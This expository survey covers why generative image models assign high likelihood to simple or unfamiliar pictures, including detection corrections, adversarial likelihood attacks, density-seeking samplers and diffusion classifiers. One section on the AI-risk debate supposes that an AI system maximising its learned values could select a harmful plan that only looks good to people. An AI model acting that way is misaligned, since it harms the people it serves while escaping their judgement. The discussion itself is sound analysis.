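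Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, tested this explanation by adding faint Gaussian noise to the house-number images. The noise raised their pixel variance only from 0.05023 to 0.05027, still well below CIFAR-10's 0.06262. This increase implies that the noise had a standard deviation of about 0.006, or 1.6 grey levels out of 255. Even so, it moved the house numbers' likelihoods from above CIFAR-10's to below them.

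Such faint noise can matter because variance differs greatly between directions in pixel space, which the total variance doesn't show. Under a Gaussian model, noise of variance σ² along a direction with variance λ lowers the average log-density by σ²/(2λ). With σ² = 0.00004, the drop is negligible along a direction with variance 1 but is one unit along a direction with variance 0.00002. By comparison, the house numbers' advantage is about 0.75 units per dimension. Fine detail, which varies little in photographs, can therefore strongly affect the likelihood while barely affecting the contrast.

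Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, proposed image complexity as the explanation. They scored 12 image collections using a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10. Flat colours had the highest likelihoods, followed by handwritten characters and clothing on black backgrounds. Random noise had the lowest, below traffic signs and varied photographs. They measured each picture's complexity by its file size after lossless compression. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between file size and likelihood was below −0.9, so ordering pictures from smallest to largest file would nearly reproduce their order from highest to lowest likelihood.

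In a controlled experiment, they also simplified random noise by averaging it over larger and larger blocks. The likelihood rose at every stage, and they concluded that the lower complexity was responsible. But averaging also reduces contrast. With blocks 32 pixels wide, the standard deviation of the values falls from about 74 grey levels to 2.3, so the lower variance could also explain the rise. Lu and colleagues' noise test separates the two explanations better.

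If complexity inflates the likelihood of simple pictures, subtracting it should help. Serrà and colleagues use the score

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

where L is the compressed file size and both terms are in bits per dimension. A high score marks a picture as unfamiliar. The compressor serves as a general-purpose image model, and the score measures how much worse the trained model describes the picture. A house number is easy for both, but the compressor has the advantage, because Glow has learned to describe other pictures.

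Detection is usually measured by the AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar picture is scored as more unusual than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5. For house numbers under the CIFAR-10 model, likelihood alone gave an AUROC of 0.083, so a random house number had a higher likelihood than a random CIFAR-10 picture about 92 per cent of the time. Correcting for complexity raised the AUROC to 0.950. The gain was much smaller for photographs similar in complexity to CIFAR-10's, such as those in TinyImageNet, where the AUROC rose from 0.663 to 0.716.

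### Entropy

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, explained the role of complexity with a standard identity. If pictures come from a distribution Q, their average log-likelihood under a model P is

−KL(Q‖P) − H(Q)

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly the model fits these pictures. The second term, their entropy, measures how unpredictable they are and doesn't depend on the model. The model can fit house numbers worse than it fits photographs and still assign them a higher average likelihood, if their entropy is low enough.

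In the original experiment, a Glow model trained on house numbers gave new house numbers 2.057 bits per dimension, compared with 2.389 from the CIFAR-10 model. Both figures include the entropy of house numbers, which cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. The difference of 0.33 bits per dimension, or about 1,020 bits per picture, is a lower limit on the CIFAR-10 model's mismatch with house numbers. This mismatch is large, but the model still gives house numbers high likelihood because their entropy is low.

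This also explains why subtracting a second model's log-likelihood helps, since the subtraction cancels the entropy too. Serrà and colleagues' complexity correction, for example, uses the compressor as the second model.

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem point out a limitation of the identity. If house numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs don't overlap at all, a perfect model of the photographs would give house numbers zero density, regardless of any difference in entropy. Actual models give them high density, so the models must be imperfect, and entropy doesn't explain where the excess density comes from.

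Density also depends on how a picture is encoded as numbers. Stretching a region of a 3,072-dimensional pixel space to twice its size in every dimension leaves all probabilities unchanged but divides the density there by 2³⁰⁷². As Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem note, Le Lan and Dinh concluded from this kind of dependence that likelihood would be an unreliable test for unfamiliar images even with a perfect model.

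### The choice of prior

A flow's prior is the distribution it assumes for its noise arrays, normally a single Gaussian. *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models* (Kamoi and Kobayashi, 2019) argued that a single Gaussian is a poor match for a collection with separate clusters, such as shoes and trousers. An invertible, continuous map can't split one connected region into two, so it leaves a region of high density connecting the clusters.

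The choice of prior can affect how much likelihood a model assigns to unfamiliar inputs. In an experiment with two clusters of points in a plane, a model with a single Gaussian prior gave an average log-density of −3.25 to the training points and −4.87 to points in the gap between the clusters. With a prior made of two separate Gaussians, the gap's average fell to −40.11. In an experiment with real images, Glow was trained on trousers and sneakers and tested on handwritten digits. Using two Gaussians instead of one raised the digits' average negative log-likelihood from 1,372 to 2,680, which means the digits received a lower likelihood.

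Separate clusters aren't the main cause, though. When Kamoi and Kobayashi trained Glow on sneakers alone, with a single Gaussian prior, the figure for digits was only 1,595. Changing the prior also had little effect on Glow when they trained it on clusters of CIFAR-10 photographs.

A flow's log-density is the sum of a prior term and a volume term, which corrects for stretching. In the original experiment, house numbers had slightly lower prior terms than the photographs, so their higher likelihood came from the volume term. Lu and colleagues likewise found that Glow's ranking of CIFAR-10 pictures correlated more strongly with the volume term (0.9975) than with the prior term (0.588). A better prior can therefore help only to a limited extent. But Nalisnick and colleagues also built a flow whose volume term was the same for every picture, and it still gave house numbers the higher likelihood.

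### Low-dimensional data

In *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) explain both halves of the paradox by the number of independent ways pictures can vary. Their example is a three-dimensional model with two Gaussian clumps. The familiar clump is a thin disc, with standard deviation w in two directions and a much smaller e in the third. The unfamiliar clump is a needle, with standard deviation w in one direction and e in the other two. The model samples from the needle with a small probability q.

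At its centre, the needle's density is about qw/e times the disc's. With w = 1, e = 0.0001 and q = 0.001, the needle's density is ten times as high, although only one sample in a thousand comes from the needle. This ratio can grow quickly with dimension. If the needle has k fewer wide directions than the disc, it is q(w/e)ᵏ. With w/e = 10 and k = 100, the needle could have 10⁵⁰ times the disc's density even if the model drew from the needle only once in 10⁵⁰ samples.

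This explains why the paradox arises with pictures that vary in fewer ways than the training pictures, but not with pictures that vary in more ways. If a model gave high density to the more varied pictures, it would generate them, because they would take up a large volume.

Kamkari and colleagues therefore flag a picture if its likelihood or its local dimension is low. For a flow, they estimate the dimension by counting the directions in which a small change to the noise array noticeably changes the picture. For a diffusion model, they add a little noise to the picture many times and collect the scores. The scores point towards the image manifold, so the directions they don't cover should run along it. The table gives AUROCs.

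| Trained on | Tested on | Flow, likelihood | Flow, both | Diffusion, likelihood | Diffusion, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Handwritten digits | 0.073 | 0.951 | 0.240 | 0.912 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Characters from many alphabets | 0.085 | 0.864 | 0.952 | 0.959 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.063 | 0.936 | 0.064 | 0.944 |
| CIFAR-10 | Celebrity faces | 0.391 | 0.655 | 0.360 | 0.648 |
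| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

The combined method does not worsen results where likelihood already works, unlike the complexity correction, which lowered the last flow result from 0.987 to 0.771 in the same tests. But the figures for the combined method are somewhat optimistic, because they assume the best pair of thresholds at each false-alarm rate. In practice, nobody could choose that pair without examples of the unfamiliar pictures.

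The needle example shows that a good model can give unfamiliar pictures high density while assigning them almost no probability, but it doesn't explain why the needle would lie where the house numbers are. To explain this, Kamkari and colleagues cite earlier work by Kirichenko and colleagues and by Schirrmeister and colleagues, who found that the convolutional layers in flows respond mainly to local features common to most images.

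### Likelihood in diffusion models

Diffusion models have the same problem. In the table, the diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 does almost exactly as badly on house numbers as the flow. But the diffusion model trained on clothing identified characters from many alphabets as unfamiliar, while the flow gave them higher likelihoods than clothing.

For a diffusion model, the connection between simplicity and likelihood follows from denoising. Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025), in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, define the effective dimension of a picture x at noise level σ as the average squared denoising error divided by σ²:

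d_eff(x, σ) = E‖x − D(x + σε; σ)‖² / σ²

They prove that, with the ideal denoiser, this quantity determines how the average log-density of noisy copies of x changes with the noise level. At very high noise all pictures have nearly the same average, so adding up the changes gives approximately

log p(x) = constant − ∫ d_eff(x, σ) d(log σ)

A picture that is easy to denoise therefore has a high likelihood. If its effective dimension is 500 lower than another picture's over a tenfold range of noise levels, its log-likelihood is higher by 500 × ln 10, or about 1,150.

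The formula connects the explanations based on complexity, entropy and dimension. These describe much the same property, since a simple picture compresses to a small file, a collection of such pictures tends to have low entropy, and each picture has few independent ways to vary. The formula may also explain why a simple picture can receive high likelihood without being familiar. If a denoiser's bias towards smooth regions and clean edges helps it with an unfamiliar picture, its errors will be small and a likelihood estimate based on them will be high.

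Because the integral is over log σ, noise levels from 0.001 to 0.01 count as much as those from 1 to 10. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) found that complexity strongly affects the part of a diffusion model's likelihood that comes from low noise levels, and proposed another complexity-corrected ratio. When Kamkari and colleagues adapted that method to their diffusion model, it raised the AUROC for house numbers from 0.064 to 0.829 but lowered it for the reverse pair from 0.996 to 0.326.

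Guth and colleagues trained a network to output log-densities directly, using 64×64 greyscale ImageNet photographs. Two networks trained on separate sets of 100,000 photographs gave almost the same value for each picture, so the values don't depend on which photographs the network was trained on. The densities of the 50,000 test photographs differed by a factor of up to about 10¹⁴⁰⁰⁰. Small objects on blank backgrounds had the highest densities and dense textures the lowest. A constant grey picture was at the top of the range and uniform random noise at the bottom. Changing the brightness made little difference, while raising the contrast lowered the density. The high density of constant grey is consistent with Arvinte and colleagues' result, in which optimising images for high likelihood produced monochrome pictures.

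This wide range is a problem for two of the corrections. A typicality test can pick out a single picture with an unusual log-density when all samples have nearly the same value, as in a Gaussian distribution. The log-densities of real photographs don't cluster around one value, so the test has little power on single pictures and depends on averaging over batches. The photographs with the highest densities are ordinary members of the collection but also have low effective dimensions, so a rule that flags low dimension might reject them along with the unfamiliar pictures.

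Evidence from other density models trained on ImageNet is mixed. *Shaping Useful Noise* (2026) scored artificial image collections with one such model and found that the noise-like collections had lower likelihoods than photographs. But the model in *Learning Energy-Based Models from Stochastic Interpolants using Spatiotemporal Differences* (2026) gave higher densities to sharper images and lower densities to blurrier images and regular geometric patterns, so smooth or regular images don't score well under every model.

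### Training on a single picture

One possible reason simple pictures have high density is that most training collections contain some. To test this, Lu and colleagues used a trained model to find the tenth of CIFAR-10's training pictures with the lowest densities, which were the most complex, and trained new models on only those. They also trained on just the single lowest-density picture.

The old and new models ranked the CIFAR-10 test pictures in similar orders, as measured by a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. After training on the most complex tenth, the correlation was between 0.80 and 1.00 for three types of model. After training on one picture, it was 0.84 to 0.89 for Glow and 0.94 to 0.96 for iGPT, a transformer that predicts pixels one at a time. These models still gave simple pictures higher densities, although they had not been trained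 on any.

The third model, PixelCNN++, is an exception. It also predicts pixels one at a time, but with convolutional layers. After training on one picture, its correlation was only 0.13, and it seemed to rank pictures by how closely they resembled that picture in colour and texture. The effect also arises differently in different networks. Before any training, Glow's ranking had a correlation of 0.48 with the final one, while the correlations for iGPT and PixelCNN++ were close to zero. Lu and colleagues don't claim to know why training produces the same order in such different networks.

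They also report that a complexity correction based on JPEG files leaves the order of pictures within CIFAR-10 mostly unchanged. But ordinary JPEG discards fine detail, and Serrà and colleagues used lossless compressors, so their original correction may work better.

### Correcting the entropy with noise

If low entropy inflates the likelihood of simple pictures, adding noise to them should lower their likelihood. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, first confirmed this by adding noise only to house numbers. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC rose to almost 1 once the noise's standard deviation exceeded about 0.01.

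Because a practical method can't know in advance which pictures are unfamiliar, Kim and Yoon use a separate image-recognition network to compare each test picture with the training pictures. If the highest cosine similarity is s, they add Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.4 × (1 − s) to the test picture and then calculate its likelihood under the flow. A picture unlike any in the training set gets more noise, so its likelihood falls further. The method needs no further training. The table compares its AUROCs with those of other methods on the same type of flow.

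| Method | CIFAR-10 model, house numbers | CIFAR-10 model, faces | House-number model, CIFAR-10 | Digit model, clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.026 | 0.635 | 0.997 | 0.979 |
| Complexity correction | 0.794 | 0.625 | 0.991 | 0.341 |
| Typicality | 0.887 | 0.363 | 0.994 | 0.969 |
| Ratio to a second model | 0.851 | 0.702 | 0.964 | 0.087 |
| Similarity-scaled noise | 0.992 | 0.983 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
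| Similarity alone | 0.995 | 0.989 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The older corrections help with house numbers but can fail on other pairs. The complexity correction and the ratio do worse than guessing when the model was trained only on digits and the unfamiliar pictures are more complex. Scaling the noise by similarity works on all four pairs, but similarity alone does just as well without the flow. Kim and Yoon acknowledge this and don't claim to improve on similarity alone.

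In another experiment, the flow received only the noise, without the test picture. The AUROC for house numbers was 0.994, slightly higher than with the picture included. The flow's likelihood then measured only the strength of the noise, which the recognition network had set. This is good evidence that entropy strongly affects likelihood, but it doesn't show that the flow can recognise unfamiliar pictures.

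To test whether the flow contributes anything, Kim and Yoon replaced the real similarities with random numbers that separated familiar from unfamiliar pictures only moderately well (AUROC about 0.76). Adding the flow's likelihood raised the AUROC to between 0.78 and 0.82. But they ran this test only on a flow trained on pictures of house numbers, with more complex pictures as the unfamiliar ones. On those pairs, the likelihood without any added noise already has an AUROC above 0.99.

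## What images score highest when the model's likelihood is maximised

A sampler draws images in proportion to their probability, while an optimiser can search for the single image with the highest density. The results can differ greatly, because images with very high density can lie outside the typical set and almost never appear as samples.

Some researchers have searched for these high-density images by following the gradient of the likelihood, and others have changed the sampler to move towards higher densities.

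### Attacks on normalizing flows

In *Adversarial Robustness of Flow-Based Generative Models*, Pope, Balaji and Feizi (2019) attacked the likelihoods that Glow and an earlier flow, RealNVP, assign to images. They used projected gradient ascent, with a limit on how much each pixel value could change, to try to lower the likelihood of photographs and raise the likelihood of noise.

The table shows how far attacks could lower Glow's likelihood for CIFAR-10 photographs and bedroom pictures. The figures are average bits per dimension, so a higher number means a lower likelihood. The "hardened" models were also trained on attacked pictures.

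| Budget (grey levels out of 255) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, hardened | Bedrooms | Bedrooms, hardened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 6.3 | 4.7 | 5.5 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 14 | 5.0 | 8.5 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 320 | 5.3 | 15.2 | 5.0 |
| 8 | 2,000,000 | 5.9 | 27.0 | 5.6 |

A model that assigned equal probability to every possible picture would score 8 bits per dimension, and higher scores mean lower probability. A change of two grey levels, which is hard to see, was enough to make Glow assign photographs a lower probability than such a model would. Fifty rounds of the attack, limited to changes of 8 grey levels, raised RealNVP's score for celebrity faces from 2.9 to 24.9, while random noise of the same strength raised it only to 5.8.

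Pope and colleagues explain this sensitivity with a Gaussian model. For a picture at the mean, the change of a given length that lowers the log-density most lies entirely along the direction in which the training pictures vary least. If the variance in that direction is 0.00002, a change of length 0.1 lowers the log-density by 250. A random change of the same length is spread over 3,072 directions, and its component along that direction typically lowers the log-density by only about 0.08.

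The attack also worked in the other direction. Pope and colleagues started with an image of uniform random noise and changed each value by at most 8 grey levels to raise the image's likelihood under Glow. The result still looked like noise but scored 4.2 bits per dimension, which they describe as on a par with photographs. The average photograph scored 3.4, which still made it about 2,500 bits more likely than the noise image. They show individual noise images rather than an average, but one is enough to prove that a flow can give a fairly high likelihood to a picture that is neither simple nor familiar.

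Training on attacked pictures made the models much less sensitive. In the Gaussian model, each round of such training multiplies the variance by a constant factor, which flattens the density and lowers the likelihood of ordinary pictures. Glow showed the same trade-off when trained only on attacked CIFAR-10 pictures, as its score for clean ones worsened from 3.4 to 4.7. The hardened models in the table were trained on equal numbers of clean and attacked pictures, which avoided most of this loss.

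### Six attacks on a diffusion model

Arvinte and colleagues tested whether an attacker could find pictures with both high likelihood and high complexity under a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10. All six of their attacks tried to raise the likelihood. Each update required a gradient through the whole probability flow calculation, which they shortened to 21 steps during the search and ran with 1,001 steps to measure the results. Even at 21 steps, an update took about 34 seconds and 48 gigabytes of memory, so a full run of 500 updates took nearly five hours.

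The table gives one example from each attack. Likelihoods are natural logarithms per pixel value, so a higher number here means a higher likelihood. Complexity is again the compressed file size, but now divided by the number of pixel values, and is about 1 for strong random noise.

| Attack | What the attacker could change | Log-likelihood | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original test photograph | 2.33 | 0.80 |
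| Near the photograph | Each pixel value by up to 0.06 | 3.49 | 0.78 |
| High complexity | The same, with a reward for fine detail | 2.18 | 0.88 |
| Reverse integration | The photograph's noise array, each value by up to 0.16 | 6.69 | 0.40 |
| Random region | A noise image, each value by up to 0.16 | 1.27 | 0.83 |
| Random region, simplified target | The same | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Unrestricted | Every pixel freely, starting from mid-grey | 3.72 | 0.60 |

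The simplified target was the density of the final noise array, without the correction for stretching and squeezing. In these examples, every attack that raised a photograph's likelihood also made it simpler. Arvinte and colleagues plotted the results for 20 samples and found no image with both high likelihood and high complexity. When they also rewarded the attacker for fine detail, the two goals conflicted. For one photograph, strengthening the reward thirtyfold raised the complexity from 0.79 to 0.86 and lowered the log-likelihood from 3.10 to 1.96.

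Reverse integration was the most successful attack. It runs the flow equation from the photograph to its noise array, changes the array, and runs the equation back to get a new picture. The attack limits how much the noise can change, but not how much the pixels can. Most of the new pictures were smooth and nearly a single colour, though some kept traces of the original subject. In one case, a vehicle turned into the silhouette of a cat.

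The diffusion model seems harder to fool with noise than Glow was. The random-region attack could change each value by the equivalent of about 20 grey levels, two and a half times the limit used against Glow, but none of the resulting images had a likelihood above the average for test photographs. However, this attack was the least stable of the six and sometimes diverged. Arvinte and colleagues regard that as a sign of gradient masking, in which the gradients don't lead the attack to images with higher likelihood, even though such images exist.

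The searches also missed simple pictures with very high likelihoods. Seven plain colours, used without any optimisation, scored between 4.63 and 7.55, with complexities below 0.02. Faint smooth patterns on a black background scored between 6.61 and 7.46. The unrestricted attack could have reached any of these pictures, but its example scored only 3.72. Neither this attack nor reverse integration had fully converged. A search that misses a plain colour could also miss a complex picture with high likelihood, so the result for 20 samples is only moderate evidence that no such pictures exist.

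Arvinte and colleagues conclude that the likelihood estimate is robust against attacks designed to produce images with both high likelihood and high complexity. It isn't robust in the broader sense of being hard to change, since reverse integration raised it from 2.33 to 6.69. Arvinte and colleagues also didn't try to lower the likelihood of photographs, so their results don't show whether a small perturbation could sharply lower a diffusion model's likelihood, as it did Glow's.

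### A sampler that seeks high density

Karczewski and colleagues found high-density pictures without computing a gradient of the likelihood through the whole sampler. They ran an ordinary sampler from pure noise down to a chosen noise level, then switched to a different equation for the remaining steps. In the notation used earlier, it is

dx/dσ = 2(x − D(x; σ)) / σ

This is the random sampler's equation without the fresh noise. It pulls the picture towards the denoised estimate D twice as strongly as the probability flow equation does. In the random sampler, the extra pull offsets the noise added at each step. Without that noise, the picture moves further towards regions of high density. If D stayed fixed, halving the noise level would move the picture three quarters of the way to D instead of half.

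In the Gaussian model, the finished pictures vary less than ordinary ones. Their variation in each direction is multiplied by the fraction of a deviation that the deterministic sampler keeps when it starts at the noise level of the switch. A switch at σ = 0.5 therefore keeps almost all the variation in coarse structure but removes most of it in fine detail, so the result would look blurred. A switch at σ = 10 would leave little but the average picture.

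For Gaussian data, the new equation leads to the most probable clean picture that could have produced the noisy one. For photographs, it is only an approximation. Karczewski and colleagues also derived an exact equation, but each step would take at least 6,000 times as much computation as an ordinary step on CIFAR-10, and roughly 400,000 times as much for 256×256-pixel pictures. The exact equation also requires the most probable picture to change smoothly as the noise falls, and they give an example with three Gaussian clusters in which it jumps instead.

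The approximation worked well in practice. In a test on CIFAR-10, the same noisy picture was completed once with the new equation and 512 times with the random sampler. At every noise level tested, the new equation's result was more probable than all 512 random samples. The next table compares average scores in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher likelihood.

| Model | Ordinary samples | Switch at lower noise | Switch at higher noise |
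|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4.44 | 2.65 | 0.24 |
| ImageNet, 64 pixels square | 3.16 | −2.10 | −2.74 |
| Faces (FFHQ), 256 pixels square | 1.01 | −4.01 | −2.58 |
| Churches, 256 pixels square | 0.77 | −1.15 | −0.66 |

Because these are densities, the scores can be negative. The noise levels at the switch differ between models, so only figures in the same row are comparable. The largest gap for faces is 5.02 bits per dimension, or nearly a million bits per picture. A Gaussian model allows a gap of only 0.72 bits per dimension.

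Switching at high noise produced blank images, switching at moderate noise produced cartoon-like drawings, and switching at low noise produced blurred photographs. Karczewski and colleagues report that the training datasets contained no cartoons. They also got cartoon-like and blurred pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1, which works on latent codes, even when every prompt began with "A photo of".

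The Gaussian calculation explains the blurred and blank images but not the cartoons, because a Gaussian denoiser would soften edges along with texture. The cartoons may come from the bias towards contours and smooth regions that Kadkhodaie and colleagues found in convolutional denoisers. Removing the texture from a photograph while keeping its contours would leave something like a cartoon. Karczewski and colleagues point out that cartoons and blurred pictures have few independent ways to vary. This helps explain why these images score highly, but not why the sampler produces cartoons at one noise level and blurred pictures at another.

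A direct test of the effect of detail used 192 test photographs of faces. Blurring them always raised the likelihood, and stronger blurring raised it more. Across seven levels of blur, including none, the likelihood had a 97 per cent inverse correlation with the amount of information in a picture, as measured by its compressed file size, so smaller files went with higher likelihoods.

The correlation between file size and likelihood is probably weaker among ordinary photographs. The 1,344 pictures were versions of the same 192 faces, and blur changed both quantities. Including heavily blurred versions also greatly widened the range of file sizes, which tends to raise a correlation. The experiment is strong evidence that removing detail raises the likelihood, but it doesn't give the correlation among unblurred faces.

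Karczewski and colleagues argue from these results that a good sampler must avoid the regions of highest density as well as those of low density. Earlier work had attributed the success of guidance to its avoidance of low-density images.

### Generated faces and human values

The difference between sampling and maximising also matters in a debate about the risks of advanced AI. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) sets out possible gaps in the argument that superhuman AI systems would threaten humanity's survival. Part of that argument is that such systems would probably have goals whose results people would consider terrible. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped develop the argument, had called human value fragile, meaning that a future shaped by almost the right values could be worthless if one important part were missing.

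Grace compared learning human values with learning human faces. Faces could be called fragile too, since a face without a nose doesn't look normal. But systems trained to imitate faces don't usually leave out the nose, and the post showed eight generated faces, not specially selected, as evidence. If a system can learn something as intricate as a face without leaving out an important part, it might be able to learn human values as well.

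Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, replied on Twitter: "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". Soares later explained that AI systems can learn what a face is, but that the image such a system rates most face-like wouldn't look much like a human face. Similarly, an AI system that searches for the plan its learned values rate highest might find one that scores well only because of an error in what it learned.

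Jacob Cannell, an AI researcher, objected that image generators such as diffusion models sample from a distribution of realistic pictures rather than maximising how face-like a picture is. He argued that training such a model with more computation makes its pictures more realistic, not stranger. An AI system could plan similarly, by sampling realistic plans that are likely to have good results.

Other participants thought this made the comparison with faces less relevant. They argued that a generator only has to produce typical pictures, while a system meant to outperform its examples has to select for high scores. One of them pointed out that Grace's faces came from a GAN, and that searching for the picture its discriminator scores highest would probably give something horrifying. Cannell replied that people don't usually use GANs this way, but noted that diffusion models used for planning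 produce higher-scoring and less realistic plans when the score gets more weight.

The likelihood experiments help with part of this dispute. Karczewski and colleagues found that a model of faces gave blurred and cartoon-like pictures far higher densities than ordinary samples, so the highest-scoring pictures can be unrealistic. The usual samplers practically never return such pictures, which supports Cannell's description of ordinary sampling.

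The procedure used with the network determines whether a diffusion model samples from its learned distribution or searches for high-density images. Karczewski and colleagues did both with the same pretrained networks, changing only the equation for the later steps. Most text-to-image systems don't sample exactly from the distribution they learned, because guidance strengthens the effect of the prompt. The success of diffusion models therefore doesn't show that a future AI system would choose its plans by sampling.

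The likelihood experiments also don't test exactly what Soares described. "Maximally facelike" could refer to several different scores, and each may have a different winner:

- Under the density of the pixels, blurred and cartoon-like pictures beat realistic faces.
- Under the density of the starting noise, the highest-scoring input is an array of zeros. One participant gave an example in which a GAN turned this array into an ordinary face.
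- Under the score of a face recogniser, the winner would be the picture that the recogniser is most certain contains a face. This seems closest to what Soares meant.

Bayes' rule shows how the recogniser's score differs from the density of the pixels:

log p(face | x) = log p(x | face) − log p(x) + constant

Here p(x | face) is the density of a picture among photographs of faces, and p(x) is its density among pictures in general. A blank picture can score highly on both, and then the subtraction removes its advantage. The picture with the highest density under a face model therefore needn't be the one a recogniser scores as most face-like. Nobody in the exchange reported searching for the picture a recogniser would score highest.

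Even a search of that kind would leave the comparison with human values unsettled. Some participants said that the main worry had always been whether an AI system would act on human values, not whether it could learn them. A generator's ability to draw noses isn't evidence about how a system would act. Ege Erdil, another participant, raised the separate problem that people recognise faces almost perfectly but are much worse at recognising good outcomes and the plans that lead to them. A system could therefore learn people's judgements accurately and still give its highest score to a harmful plan that looks good to them. There may be no way to check a plan as reliably as people can tell a blurred face from a normal photograph.

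## Using a generator to classify images and flag unfamiliar ones

Bayes' rule can turn an image generator into a classifier. Suppose a model gives the probability density of a picture within each class, such as cats or trucks, and the classes are equally common. The most probable class is then the one in which the picture has the highest density. A generator that already accepts class names or prompts can do this without further training.

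### Classification by denoising error

A diffusion classifier adds noise to a picture and denoises it once under each class description. It then picks the class whose description gives the smallest average error. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, write the probability of class y as

p(y | x) = exp(−L(y)) / Σ exp(−L(k)), with L(y) = E[ wₜ ‖ε̂(xₜ, t, y) − ε‖² ]

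Here ε̂(xₜ, t, y) is the denoiser's noise estimate given class y, wₜ is a weight for step t, and the sum runs over all classes k. With the right weights, −L(y) is a lower bound on the log-density of the image within class y, up to a small constant. The classifier uses this bound in place of the log-density.

As an example, suppose that a classifier has to choose between cat, dog and truck, and that it uses three noise levels. The weighted errors for one photograph might be:

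| Description | Low noise | Medium noise | High noise | Total | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 4.0 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 10.0 | 72% |
| Dog | 4.1 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 11.0 | 27% |
| Truck | 4.3 | 5.2 | 4.5 | 14.0 | 1% |

The exponentials of −10, −11 and −14 are in the ratio 1 : 0.37 : 0.018, and dividing each by their sum gives the probabilities. Only the differences between the totals matter, so adding 100 to all three would not change the answer. An attacker who raised the cat total by 0.6 and lowered the dog total by 0.6 would change the answer to "dog".

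The method is slow, since ten classes and 1000 noise levels require 10,000 network evaluations per picture. Chen and colleagues modified the network's last layer so that it estimates the noise for all ten classes at once. They also tried fewer noise levels, which hardly affected accuracy on clean pictures but clearly lowered it on attacked ones.

### Shape, texture and human judgements

Cue-conflict images, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin, show whether a classifier relies on shape or texture. Shape bias is the share of "cat" answers among all "cat" or "elephant" answers, averaged over many such images. In *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (2023), Jaini, Clark and Geirhos measured a shape bias of 99 per cent for a diffusion classifier built on Imagen, a pixel-space text-to-image model, and 93 per cent for one built on Stable Diffusion. People score about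 96 per cent, while standard classifiers trained on ImageNet mostly choose the texture.

Training on noisy pictures may explain part of this difference. Noise hides fine texture before it hides large outlines, so a denoiser has to rely on shape at high noise levels. Jaini and colleagues also found that training an ordinary classifier on pictures with the same kind of noise raised its shape bias, so a classifier can rely on shape without being a generator.

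Controversial stimuli test more directly whether models match human judgements. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte introduced these synthetic images in 2020. An optimiser adjusts an image until two models confidently give it different labels, such as 3 and 7. If a person sees a single digit in the image, at most one of the models can match that person's judgement. The researchers made these images for handwritten digits and for the CIFAR-10 classes, and asked people how probable each class was.

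A generative classifier with a separate image model for each digit best predicted people's answers for digits. For CIFAR-10, the best predictor was the Joint Energy Model (JEM), a single network trained both to classify images and to model their density. Both predicted people's answers better than purely discriminative classifiers, which learn only to assign labels, but no model fully explained the answers.

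A model that matches people on these images isn't necessarily robust to small perturbations. When Chen and colleagues attacked a version of JEM with a perturbation budget of 8/255, it classified only 8.20 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

### The Robust Diffusion Classifier

Chen and colleagues found that a plain diffusion classifier was also fragile, with a robust accuracy of 35.94 per cent at 8/255. They blamed flaws in the trained network, because they calculated that an optimal diffusion classifier would score 100 per cent. But they defined the optimal model as one fitted to both the training and test pictures. Such a model contains the clean original of every attacked picture and its correct label, and the attacked copy lies closer to that original than to almost anything else. The calculation therefore doesn't show that a perfect model would be equally robust on new photographs.

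The Robust Diffusion Classifier adds a step called likelihood maximisation before classification. This step changes the picture by up to 8/255 per value, in five updates, to reduce the denoising error without using any class name. This is meant to move an attacked picture back to a region where the denoiser works well. The table shows accuracy, in per cent, on 512 CIFAR-10 test pictures. The last column is for an attack that shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their values directly.

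| Method | No attack | 8/255 per value | Total length 0.5 | Shifted pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on 8/255 attacks | 93.36 | 70.90 | 69.73 | 2.93 |
| DiffPure | 90.97 | 44.53 | 72.65 | 12.89 |
| Likelihood maximisation, then an ordinary classifier | 87.89 | 71.68 | 75.00 | 87.50 |
| Plain diffusion classifier | 93.55 | 35.94 | 76.95 | 93.55 |
| Robust Diffusion Classifier | 89.85 | 75.67 | 82.03 | 89.45 |

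The Robust Diffusion Classifier did well against all three attacks, but the classifier trained on one type of attack failed against shifted pixels. The plain diffusion classifier had exactly the same accuracy with and without shifted pixels. Either these shifts hardly affect it or the attack failed to find the harmful ones.

The figure of 75.67 per cent comes from AutoAttack with approximate gradients, which treat likelihood maximisation as if it returned its input unchanged. Exact gradients require second derivatives and so much memory that Chen and colleagues could test them only on a version with one update instead of five. On that version, robust accuracy was 69.53 per cent with exact gradients and 69.92 per cent with approximate ones, so they concluded that the approximation was good enough. They also found that the gradients hardly varied between runs, so random noise, which protects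 DiffPure, can't be the main explanation for the robustness.

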